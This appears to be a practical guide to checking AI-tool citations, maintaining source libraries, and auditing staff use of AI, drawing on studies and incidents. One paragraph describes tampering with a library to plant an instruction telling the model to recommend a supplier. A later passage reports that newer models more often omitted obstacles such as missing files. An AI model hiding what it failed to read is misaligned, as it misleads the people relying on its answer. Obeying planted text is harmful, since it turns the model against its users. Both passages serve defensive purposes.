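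When the phrase turned up again in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage came from a random document, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Most of the altered passages were useless as evidence. When the model received nothing else, it reproduced its earlier statement in only 14–21% of cases, compared with 30–43% when it received passages it had originally cited.

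The 57% is a share of planted phrases in the worst of the three conditions, not a share of citations as the paper's abstract describes it, so it doesn't mean that more than half of a tool's citations are unfaithful. The experiment also doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. In the Rocky example, the model also cited two of its original sources, and it may have used those and merely added Nixon. But a few matching words were often enough for a source to be cited, at least in this one model, so a quick glance for the right phrase is a poor check.

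Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from its training should omit the citation or give "model memory" as the source. A reviewer would then know which claims to look up elsewhere. This only helps if the model correctly reports where a claim came from, and their experiment gives reason to doubt that it does.

### Citing while writing or citing afterwards

A tool can add citations as it writes each sentence, or finish the answer and then search for sources that support it. Wallat and colleagues regard citations found in a separate later search as unfaithful by design, because they can't reflect how the model arrived at the answer. These citations may still support the answer better than those added during writing.

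Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four generation-time methods and four post-hoc methods on four collections of questions and claims, nearly all with the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In their results, coverage is the share of expected citations that appear in the answer. Correctness combines precision, *P* (the share of the tool's citations that are right), with recall, *R* (the share of the right citations that it found), as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only if both are high. The table shows the "advanced" method of each kind.

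| Collection | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (ALCE) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| Long documents (LongBench-Cite) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| Scientific papers (REASONS) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 77% |

Only the fact-checking results clearly show the trade-off that Saxena and colleagues describe as consistent, in which citing afterwards covers more and citing while writing is more precise. On the general questions, citing afterwards did better on both coverage and correctness, and on the other two collections correctness was nearly equal. Even in fact-checking, the trade-off shrinks with simpler methods that just add a search. With those methods, citing while writing reached 77% correctness and 70% coverage,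 against 67% and 75% for citing afterwards.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing either, because the advanced method that adds citations afterwards also searches repeatedly and verifies the citations it attaches. The coverage figures are also a little puzzling, because the paper defines coverage in almost the same words as recall, yet reports 27% coverage and 88% recall for the same method on the fact-checking claims. But a human assessment agrees with most of the table. Two university library staff judged that every claim had proper support in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of the others.

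For most high-stakes work, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer has been generated. This seems sensible for a manager with one question about leave, who needs a passage she can open that supports the answer. An organisation that wants the tool to follow its policies as they change also needs faithfulness, and should test for it separately.

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the model drafts an answer, a checking model tests whether the documents support each claim, and the tool then selects the useful evidence and rewrites the answer from it. In experiments with five open models, this significantly improved the citations without making the answers less correct.

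### Verifying the library

No method of citing can make up for the wrong documents, so somebody has to look after the library. The basic instrument is a register that lists each source with its owner, authority, version, review date and access rights. For the leave question, part of it might look like this:

| Source | Owner | Authority | Version | Next review | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
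| Leave policy | Head of HR | Binding | January 2026 | January 2027 | All staff |
| Questions and answers on leave | HR adviser | Explanatory; the policy prevails | March 2026 | September 2027 | All staff |
| Managers' guide to long absences | Head of HR | Binding on managers | June 2025 | June 2026 (overdue) | Managers |
| Leave policy 2023 | Head of HR | Superseded | May 2023 | None | HR only, outside the tool's search |

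The owner confirms that a text is current, and the review date shows when nobody has done so. The authority column shows which source takes precedence when two conflict. If the questions-and-answers page still gives ten days, the tool should follow the policy, or at least show both figures. *A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering* recommends preserving such conflicts instead of silently using the higher-ranked passage. It also recommends recording how often the organisation updates the library and which kinds of source the library leaves out.

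Deleting a superseded file is not enough to remove its text from the tool, because passages can remain in the index and copies may survive in shared folders or old email attachments that the tool also searches. The organisation may also still need the old version. HR, for example, may need a 2023 policy to settle a dispute about leave taken in 2024. The safest arrangement is usually to keep old versions in an archive outside the tool's normal search, marked with the dates when each applied.

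The tool has to apply access rights before any passage reaches the model. If it searches personnel files on a manager's behalf and hides only the links, the answer can still reveal a colleague's illness. People with different access rights may also get different answers to the same question, so testers should use an ordinary employee's account as well as an administrator's.

To test the tool, an HR officer can write questions with known answers that target the faults described above. These could ask about a rule with an exception, a limit that changed in 2026, or "holiday". Some questions should have no answer in the library, such as one about carry-over rules at a subsidiary with its own handbook. The right response to these is that the library doesn't cover the question.

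Answerable and unanswerable questions need separate scores. Suppose the tool answers 76 of 80 answerable questions correctly but makes up an answer to 12 of 20 unanswerable ones. Its overall score is 84%, yet it invents an answer 60% of the time when the library has none. A tool can also wrongly decline questions that its library does answer.

To test faithfulness as well, the officer changes the limit from five days to six in a test copy of the library and asks again. If the tool still answers "five days" and cites the altered policy, it isn't relying on the text it cites. The officer should repeat the tests after every significant change, since a new model or a different way of splitting passages can make previously correct answers wrong.

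When a test fails, the wrong answer alone rarely shows which step caused it. Leung and colleagues built a classifier to identify that step automatically. According to TAIRC's article, it agreed with human annotators about the responsible step 57.8% of the time and identified the exact type of error 40.3% of the time. The retrieval tool therefore has to record which passages it found, how it ranked them and which ones the model received. With that record, the officer can find the earliest step at which the exception for parental leave disappeared, and repair it.

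The library also needs protection against tampering. Someone with access could alter a figure in a policy, or add text addressed to the model, such as an instruction to recommend a particular supplier. An organisation can limit who may add or change documents and have a second person approve changes to binding ones. It can also store a digital fingerprint of each approved version to detect later alterations. The tool's designers should make it treat documents as information and never as instructions, but models don't do this reliably enough for the organisation to drop the other precautions. A tool that searches the open web needs even more caution, because the organisation controls hardly any of the pages it finds.

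### The State Farm filings

Good sources don't help if staff wrongly believe their tool searches them. In 2026, lawyers for the insurer State Farm apologised to a Los Angeles court for AI-generated errors in their filings. One of them had used an AI tool called Irys, according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*. She wrongly believed that it worked with her firm's subscription to Westlaw, an established legal research service, and that it checked citations itself. She later confirmed seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings, along with some wrong case titles and quotations that don't appear in the cases she cited.

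The homeowner's lawyers found the errors. The firm, Musick, Peeler & Garrett, then filed corrected versions, according to *Incident 1658* in the AI Incident Database. The lead trial lawyer told the court that he hadn't known his colleague had used AI.

At Boies Schiller, the person assigned to check citations missed one kind of authority. Here, a lawyer thought the software had checked them. Her mistake is understandable because suppliers of legal tools have encouraged that belief. CalMatters cites research by Stanford law professor Daniel Ho and colleagues, who found that a couple of companies had overstated their tools' ability to guarantee that citations weren't invented. Even if the tool had really been connected to Westlaw, it could have looked cases up, but there would have been no guarantee that it had looked up these ones.

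Staff therefore need to know what a tool searches before they rely on it. A short on-screen notice could show the library's name, the date of its last update, what it leaves out and whether anything checks the citations. Looking up any one of the seven cases in Westlaw would also have exposed the mistake.

### Missing files that nobody hears about

Even staff who know exactly what a tool should search may not learn that part of it was unavailable. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour on a page headed "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's summary that both models otherwise performed much like their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most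 tests of whether they behave as intended. An organisation can't assume that a newer model will be better at reporting what it failed to read.

Suppose the manager asks the tool to compare the 2023 and 2026 leave policies, but the 2026 file won't open. If the tool reports the failure, she has to phone HR. If it instead writes a fluent comparison from the 2023 file and an old summary, she gets a wrong answer with real citations, and nothing in the text prompts her to look for the missing document.

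OpenAI found that added instructions substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, so it is worth telling a tool to list anything it couldn't open. A log is more dependable because the software around the model can record every file the tool tried to open and show the failures next to the answer, whatever the model writes. The HR officer can test both safeguards by removing the 2026 policy from the test library and asking for the comparison again.

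## How can staff check that an answer's sources support it, and do they?

Testing a tool with a missing file shows how it tends to behave, but not whether a particular answer is right. To check that, someone has to compare the answer with its sources, which is simple, slightly tedious and easy to skip.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The check has seven steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, each of which could be right or wrong by itself.
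2. Open the source that the tool cites for each claim.
3. Find the passage that should support the claim.
4. Judge whether the passage states or implies it.
5. Check the source's date and authority.
6. Look for another source that contradicts the claim.
7. Record the result.

Suppose the manager asks her company's tool how much unused leave her staff can carry over and when they must take it. The tool answers, "Staff returning from parental leave can carry over all their unused leave. Other staff can carry over up to ten days, and everyone must take carried-over leave by 31 March." It cites the January 2026 leave policy for parental leave, the 2023 leave policy for the ten days, and the managers' guide to long absences for the deadline.

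This answer has two sentences but three claims, because the second sentence contains both a limit and a deadline. When the manager separates the claims, each one has to keep its conditions. For example, "Staff can carry over all their unused leave" is false because it leaves out the words about parental leave.

She starts with parental leave. The exception in the 2026 policy doesn't use the word "all", but it implies the claim, because these staff can carry over everything if no limit applies. She should also read the paragraphs before and after it, where any further exception is likely to be.

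The 2023 policy does give ten days, so the second citation supports its claim, but the 2026 policy has replaced that document. If the source library has a register, she can find this in one line of it. Otherwise she has to look for a newer version herself.

A recent, relevant source can still lack authority. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, rated the references of nine AI systems on five criteria, including currency, relevance and authority. In one example, they gave a social media post the top mark for currency and relevance but the bottom mark for authority.

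The deadline is the hardest of the three claims to check. The managers' guide has a section on carrying over leave after a long absence, which tells managers to agree dates with the employee but gives no deadline. A hurried reader could accept this citation because the page is about the right subject. The manager should search the whole guide for "March" and "carry". If she finds no deadline, she should mark the claim "not supported" rather than "false", because another document may contain it.

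Finally, she searches the library for anything that contradicts the answer. HR's questions-and-answers page comes up, and it also gives ten days. That looks like confirmation, but whoever wrote the page took the figure from the old policy. A second source adds little if it copied the first. Her record might look like this:

| Claim | What the cited source contains | Result | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
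| Staff returning from parental leave can carry over all unused leave | The 2026 policy lifts the five-day limit for them | Supported | Keeps it |
| Other staff can carry over up to ten days | The 2023 policy gives ten days, but the 2026 policy replaced it and gives five | Superseded | Changes it to five days |
| Everyone must take carried-over leave by 31 March | The guide discusses carry-over but gives no deadline | Not supported | Removes it and asks HR |

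The record should also include her name, the date and, ideally, a copy of each supporting passage. Pasting a passage takes a few seconds and is better evidence of checking than ticking a box, because she has to find the passage first.

### How long it takes, and what to check first

Checking this example would probably take about 15 minutes: one to split the answer into claims, two to check parental leave, four for the ten days, six for the deadline and two to write the record. Unsupported claims take longest because the reader has to go through a whole document to confirm that something isn't there. At five minutes a claim, a report with 40 claims would take more than three hours to check, which may be longer than the tool saved.

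Suppose a policy officer has that report and one hour, enough for about twelve claims. She would do best to start where a minute of checking prevents the most harm:

priority = *p* × *h* / *t*

A claim's priority for checking is *p* × *h* / *t*, where *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *h* is the harm if it is, and *t* is the time the check takes in minutes. Suppose an appeal deadline has a 10% chance of being wrong, a harm of 100 on an invented scale, and a five-minute check. Its priority is 2. A background statistic with a 30% chance of being wrong, a harm of 5 and the same checking time has a priority of 0.3. The deadline comes first, although the statistic is three times as likely to be wrong.

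Nobody will do this sum for every sentence, so the officer can begin with the claims that would change the decision if they were wrong. The names, dates, amounts and policy references on Oregon's list are a good guide to which claims those are. Quotations are also worth checking early because they take little time. A claim with no citation needs a source before she can use it.

She should keep a few of her twelve checks for claims chosen at random, in case she misjudges which claims are risky. If 8 of the 40 claims lack support, five random picks will miss all eight about 31% of the time, so finding support for all five is only mild reassurance. Finding even one unsupported claim is a good reason to check the rest or discard the report. She can also ask the tool for a shorter report, with fewer claims to check.

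### How often the cited page supports the claim

*p* can be surprisingly high. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models as "deep research agents", which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with links. The 130 queries came from two existing test collections. For each sentence with a link, software checked whether the link worked and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's factual claims.

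For the eleven commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. The three open models often failed to produce a report with valid citations. The table shows results for six of the commercial models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
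| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Opening the link and glancing at the page is therefore almost useless as a check. With GPT-5.4, seeing that the page is on the right topic should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that it supports the answer only from 48% to about 51%, assuming that every supporting page is also relevant. Nearly all the failures are like the 31 March deadline, where the reader has to look for the passage itself. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than their predecessors in the table, so a newer version is not always safer.

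Onweller and colleagues found that sources supported answers less often when models searched more. They limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls, mostly searches and page visits. GPT-5.4's rate of support fell from 79% with 2 calls to 46% with 10 and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% with 2 calls to 58% with 150. The average drop is 42 percentage points, which the abstract gives as "approximately 42%". The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so a long report with dozens of working links may look more thorough than a short one but have weaker support.

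Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. That is plausible, but an agent with two calls may also make fewer and easier claims, and the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The exact percentages call for caution, because several features of the test would make the models look worse than they are. The test checked only whether the cited page supported each claim, so claims that failed weren't necessarily false, and it counted uncertain cases as failures. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to every earlier sentence there without a link of its own, including sentences the link may not have been meant to support. The judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page when it assessed relevance. The paper doesn't specify whether the same limit applied when it checked support for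 the claims, but if it did, the judge would have missed any support further down the page.

The judge model could also err in either direction, and Onweller and colleagues report no rate of agreement for the 50 to 100 judgements they reviewed by hand. The sample may also be smaller than 130 queries, because several models produced valid citations for 83.3%, 93.3% or 96.7% of queries. No whole number out of 130 gives those percentages, but 25, 28 and 29 out of 30 do.

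The researchers work for PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that may have a commercial interest in such checks. Suppliers have since replaced the leading models they tested, and the study left out tools that search an organisation's own documents. But the gap between relevance and support is so wide that these limitations are unlikely to explain all of it. An organisation could run the seven steps on about a hundred claims to get a figure for its own tool.

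### Do people open the sources?

People seem to trust a chatbot's answers more when they include citations, even irrelevant ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For part of the group, the citations were taken at random from other people's questions.

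Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The study counted a citation as checked if a participant moved the mouse over it, which showed its web address. By this generous standard, participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%.

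People who checked an answer's citations trusted the answer less. The abstract says trust decreased when people checked, but the experiment didn't assign anyone to check. The addresses may have put people off, or they may have looked because they already had doubts, as the researchers' theory of trust predicts. When people looked at random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). This suggests that even a glance can remove the unearned trust that random citations add, but the evidence comes from only 193 checked answers.

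Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people, representative of US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Reference links increased trust on average, though they did so significantly on only three of the nine questions. The average increase was about the same whether the links were valid or were broken, invalid or made up. Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share the answer, and didn't ask whether participants had noticed the bad links. If many had, their ratings should have been lower.

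In the same experiment, coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was made people trust the answers less, but it also made them click less and spend less time on the results. Designers who want people to check sources more evidently can't rely on doubt alone. People clicked more and spent more time when answers had reference links than when they didn't.

Ouyang and Narechania observed more directly whether people check sources. They asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers, but did not mention references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few for a reliable percentage, but they clicked strikingly little given that their task was to assess accuracy.

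None of these participants was doing a job in which a wrong answer would harm a client or reach a court. Staff may check more often when they have to sign the result, though the lawyers at Boies Schiller and State Farm's law firm had strong reason to check and still let false citations through. An organisation shouldn't assume that staff open links just because the tool provides them. It can make checking easier by having the tool display the relevant passage beside each claim. Onweller and colleagues mention, for instance, that Anthropic offers developers a feature that returns the exact place in a document each citation refers to.

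### What automatic checkers can and can't do

If people rarely check sources, software could do some of the checking. An automatic citation checker follows the first four of the seven steps. It splits the text into claims, fetches each cited source, selects the text to compare and uses a model to assess whether that text supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues' test system is one example, and the checking model in VeriCite does a similar job before the user sees the answer. Some checkers break sentences down further, into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, to make it easier to detect one wrong date among several correct facts.

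Onweller and colleagues cite scores for some earlier checkers. On AttributionBench, a 2024 collection of claims and sources, a version of GPT-3.5 trained specifically for the task scored 80% on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall separately for supported and unsupported claims, then averages the two results. CiteGuard, a 2025 system that retrieves further text before it decides, was 68% accurate in a test of matching scientific statements to the right papers. Current models may well do better than these older systems.

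Such scores also depend on human labels, which can be ambiguous. Seo and colleagues (2025) compared automatic fact-checkers on 14 test collections and found that ambiguous labels substantially changed which checkers scored best. People can reasonably disagree about whether "no limit applies" implies "all unused leave", so a checker that disagrees with a human label isn't necessarily wrong.

An imperfect checker can still save a lot of time. Suppose a report has 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported, and a checker classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It flags 16 of the unsupported claims and, by mistake, 16 of the supported ones. A person who reads only those 32 at three minutes each needs about an hour and a half instead of five hours. But 4 unsupported claims remain among the 68 that the checker passed, so she should read a few of those as well.

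When the AI tool makes fewer unsupported claims, most of the checker's flags are false alarms. If only 5 of the 100 claims are unsupported, the same checker will flag 4 of them along with 19 sound ones. A reviewer who finds that about five out of six flags are wrong may stop taking them seriously.

The checker and the tool can also share a weakness. Language models that judge text sometimes favour longer answers or their own output. It is therefore sensible to choose a checker from a different supplier, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

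Even a perfect check of whether sources support an answer's claims would pass the claim about ten days' leave, because the 2023 policy does give that figure. A simple program without AI could catch the error by looking up the cited document in the register and flagging it if it has been superseded. A person still has to decide which of two conflicting sources applies to the case, and notice when an answer leaves out something important.

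### The West Midlands Police report

In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, a council-run body that advises on safety at events, about a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the group advised that away fans should get no tickets. After an outcry, its chair asked the police for a written report on their intelligence so that the group could reconsider the matter on 24 October.

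According to that report, Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. In a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary relays one interviewee's explanation that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and was "an AI hallucination" (Cooke, 2026).

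Several people could have caught it. The commander who wrote the report apparently had approval from the most senior level of the force. Some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force hadn't properly validated all the material it relied on. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee found that the police had failed to do "even basic due diligence" and criticised the safety advisory group for not challenging the evidence enough.

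Opening the source would have exposed the invented match. If Copilot supplied a link, the page could not have contained a genuine record of the game. If it didn't, staff needed to find a source, and either club's results for that season would have shown within a minute or two that the match never happened. Looking for contrary evidence should also have worked. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision* reports that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled". Guildford later abandoned that account, but if any officer did find nothing in those systems, that was already a reason to doubt that the match had happened.

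Finding the report's other errors required closer reading. It said that 5,000 police officers were deployed for Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a match in Paris. Comparing the claim with a good note of that earlier conversation would have revealed the mix-up, but the officer who took notes by hand threw them away after turning them into an email.

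Some of the errors had causes other than AI. Cooke blames the police's overstatement of the danger from Maccabi's fans on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. People who are already convinced are unlikely to look for a contrary source unless a procedure requires it.

The invented match can't have caused the decision of 16 October, because it appeared in a report written a week later. However, the Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter of 10 October already contained some claims about Amsterdam from an AI search, and the group had that letter before deciding.

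A written record of each claim's source would have prevented a second failure, in which Guildford gave MPs the wrong source for the West Ham claim. He told them in December that it came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from Google and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this a few days later. The committee accepted that he hadn't meant to mislead it, because staff had not initially told him that they had used Copilot, apparently without authorisation. If they had written "Copilot, not yet verified" beside the claim, he would have known where it came from, and the commander would have known not to use it.

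The IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, along with a senior officer and a staff member, for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to help keep it out of briefings. The investigation covers those who oversaw the report as well as the person who ran the searches.

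The inspectorate's final report recommends that police forces robustly check the quality of intelligence produced with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommends guidance that members of safety advisory groups should declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the material. That guidance will be easier to follow if it specifies how to do the check. For example, to verify a claim about a past football match, the reviewer could look up the competition's official results and write down the date, the page and her name.

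## How can an organisation audit whether staff use AI tools correctly?

A rule that a person must always verify AI material is useful only if staff follow it. Managers may not know whether they do, just as the chief constable of West Midlands Police didn't know that his staff had used Copilot. Regular audits of AI use can show managers how often staff break the rules, and why.

### What correct use covers

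Correct use means staff use an approved tool for an approved purpose, enter only permitted data, check the sources, record the review, and disclose the use of AI where a rule requires it. The US Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, in force since February 2026, covers all of these in some form. Staff may put sensitive data only into tools inside an approved "trust boundary", the part of the IT system where the department controls access. The same chatbot can fall on both sides of that boundary. Its "work" mode may read private files if the department has authorised it, but its "web" mode sends prompts over public networks, and staff may not enter sensitive data there.

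The policy also requires a person to review any output used in an official document. Official content that AI wrote or "significantly influenced" should carry a note naming the tool and the date. The US tax agency has tighter rules on some points. Its staff must not enter sensitive taxpayer data into generative AI tools or use them to make binding determinations, according to *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Valdez, 2026).

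An auditor needs narrower wording than this. Two reasonable people could disagree about whether AI "significantly influenced" a letter if it only shortened the opening paragraph. The tenants' advice service with twenty advisers might instead require a note on any letter in which AI wrote a complete sentence. Its criteria could look like this:

| Criterion | Evidence | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
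| Approved tool and purpose | Tool log and type of case | An adviser used the tool on an eviction case reserved for the solicitor |
| Permitted data | Prompt and attachments | An adviser pasted a tenant's medical report into a public chatbot |
| Sources checked | Check record with supporting passages | The record names the guidance but contains no passage |
| Review recorded | Reviewer's name, time and changes | The adviser approved her own letter when a colleague should have |
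| AI use disclosed | The letter as sent | The note is missing |

The auditor should also score separately whether each letter was right, because an adviser can send a correct letter without opening the guidance, or a wrong one after following every rule. If advisers who followed the rules sent most of the wrong letters, the service needs to improve the rules.

### The audit cycle

A use audit has nine steps:

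1. List the AI tools that staff use, including unapproved ones.
2. Write the criteria and tell staff what they are.
3. Confirm that the records needed to apply them exist.
4. Draw a sample.
5. Score each item, with a second auditor scoring some of them independently.
6. Interview staff.
7. Report the findings and their causes.
8. Correct the causes.
9. Repeat the audit.

Suppose the auditor finds that 9 of 150 letters have no supporting passage in the check record. The advisers tell her that links to the source library don't open from home, and she learns that seven of the nine letters were written on days when the adviser worked from home. Repairing the links will help more than reminding staff to check sources. She should also talk to a few advisers whose letters passed, since an adviser who leaves all her check records until Friday afternoon will also have tidy files.

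Each finding should give the criterion, the number of faults out of the number of items examined, the cause and the likely harm. It should also give the name of the person who will correct the cause and a date for the correction, because organisations often leave known weaknesses alone. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026), which covers 26 of the largest government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, reports that repeat findings rose from 33% to 42% of all findings in a year. Those figures cover internal controls in general, not only AI.

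The auditor shouldn't be the person who used the tool, and preferably shouldn't be the person who bought it or sets the targets for using it. The US employment law firm Ogletree suggests a team from compliance, human resources, IT and legal. At least one member also has to know the work being audited. An IT specialist can see that an adviser opened the guidance, but probably not that she overlooked an exception in it. A small charity could swap auditors with a similar charity nearby.

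Somebody also has to ask whether the audits happen. The UK National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (May 2026) gives public bodies' audit and risk committees questions to put to managers. They cover whether the organisation has documented principles on acceptable use and traceability, who is accountable, and whether managers are dealing with over-reliance on automation. One question is whether senior leaders assure themselves that the organisation meets its legal and ethical obligations "in practice". The guide contains no method for sampling staff use, so managers could easily give a confident "yes" without evidence. A committee would do better to ask how many items were examined and how many failed.

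Ogletree suggests a comprehensive audit at least once a year, if not every quarter, with extra reviews after the organisation adopts a new tool, the law changes or a compliance problem arises. The firm puts tools for hiring or discipline first, but says a simple scheduling tool may deserve priority if it handles very sensitive data. The volume of work also affects how often audits are needed. If the advice service sends 2,000 AI-assisted letters every six months and 2% have a serious fault, about 40 faulty letters will go out between half-yearly audits, and about 20 between quarterly ones.

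### Finding the tools that nobody approved

The inventory comes first because an audit of only the approved tools can miss most of staff's AI use. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that 12,000 public servants visited about 400 AI websites between April and August 2025. Microsoft's security software rated 244 of them unsafe. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI site the government had approved, accounted for 6% of staff's use of popular generative AI sites.

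Those percentages measure use rather than harm. The ministry in charge could see which sites staff visited and how large their queries and uploads were, but it could not monitor whether they had uploaded personal information. Some visits may have been harmless, but the auditors couldn't tell how many. Staff could also bypass the data protection in Copilot, the approved tool, by using it in Chrome or Firefox without signing in to their work account. The government's voluntary course covered which data staff could enter, but only 1,800 of 55,000 staff had completed it.

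The auditors recommended blocking unsafe sites, making sure all staff take the training, and setting targets for Copilot use. The ministry replied that it had since blocked high-risk sites and that Copilot had reached about 23,000 users a month, figures the auditors have not yet checked.

Network records are a good place to start looking for unapproved tools. The US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration recommended that the tax agency identify visits to outside AI sites from its traffic logs and restrict access to those sites. But an adviser who photographs a tenancy agreement with her own phone to upload to a chatbot won't appear in those logs. The auditor also has to ask staff what they use, preferably with a promise that honest answers won't lead to discipline. She should also ask why they use it. If half the advisers use a public chatbot because the approved tool can't read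 scanned documents, blocking the chatbot may move the work to their phones.

A register of AI tools can leave out uses that have not been formally assessed. An audit in New South Wales found 357 AI tools in use across 21 of 26 agencies, according to iTnews' *NSW auditor*. By 2026, all ten agencies that the Audit Office of NSW examined for their use of AI had registers, but four listed only uses that had gone through the state's formal assessment. Agencies themselves named staff's use of unauthorised generative AI as one of their difficulties, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*.

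Suppliers also add AI features to software that an organisation already owns. The National Audit Office warns that users don't always notice them, so the inventory should list features as well as products, with the approved purpose and permitted data for each.

### What a log must hold

The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) examined two chat tools that the department gives its clinical staff (VA OIG, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, 2026). The inspectors searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI.

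This is very weak evidence that the tools were safe. The reporting form had no category for AI, and nobody could identify which medical records staff had written with AI. A patient safety manager might well have filed a mistake under its effect on the patient without knowing that a chatbot had drafted the note. The inspectors also cite a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a 1.5% rate of fabricated content, with 44% of the fabrications serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

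The inspectors learned more from 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues. Of these, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. Staff were using the chat tools for much the same work as a dedicated note-writing tool, for which VA leaders required safeguards such as testing before deployment and continuing monitoring. The leaders had not applied these safeguards to the chat tools, which they had compared to search engines. The department has promised guidance, quality checks and better reporting by April 2027.

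To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs a log that links the AI output to the finished document:

| The log records | The auditor can then establish |
|---|---|
| User, date, case and purpose | Who used the tool, and whether the policy allowed that use |
| Tool, model version and standing instructions | Whether an update coincided with new errors |
| Prompt and attachments | Whether the user entered only permitted data |
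| Passages retrieved, document versions and files that failed to open | Whether the tool had the right sources |
| The original output | What the reviewer had in front of her |
| Reviewer, checks, changes and reasons | What the review consisted of |
| The final document | What the client received, and whether it disclosed the use of AI |

The auditor needs the original output because they can't recreate it by asking the tool again. The Department of the Interior explains in its policy that the same input can produce different outputs. The department also advises staff to keep records of their AI use because the public may have a right to see them.

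The people who could act on a log must also be able to see it. The Queensland Audit Office (2025) examined how the state's transport department managed QChat, the government's AI assistant for staff. According to InnovationAus' *QChat AI tool deployed without proper safeguards*, a 2024 internal assessment had recommended monitoring usage, but this still hadn't happened. The department responsible for QChat had more data on the safety of the tool's content but hadn't shared them with the transport department. The recommendations, which the Queensland Parliament has published, include monitoring QChat and giving agencies access to that information.

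Little research shows that elaborate logging systems work. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of audit logs, monitoring and similar mechanisms. Many of the studies proposed designs, but fewer evaluated them in realistic use, and the mechanisms rarely connected technical records with human accountability. An organisation can test its own log by picking five finished letters and asking someone who didn't write them to reconstruct each one from it. If that person can't find out which version of the guidance the tool used, the log should be improved before the audit starts.

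A log this detailed contains clients' personal data and shows in detail how employees work. The organisation should limit who can read the log and how long it is kept. The law also restricts how far an employer may monitor staff.

### How many items to examine

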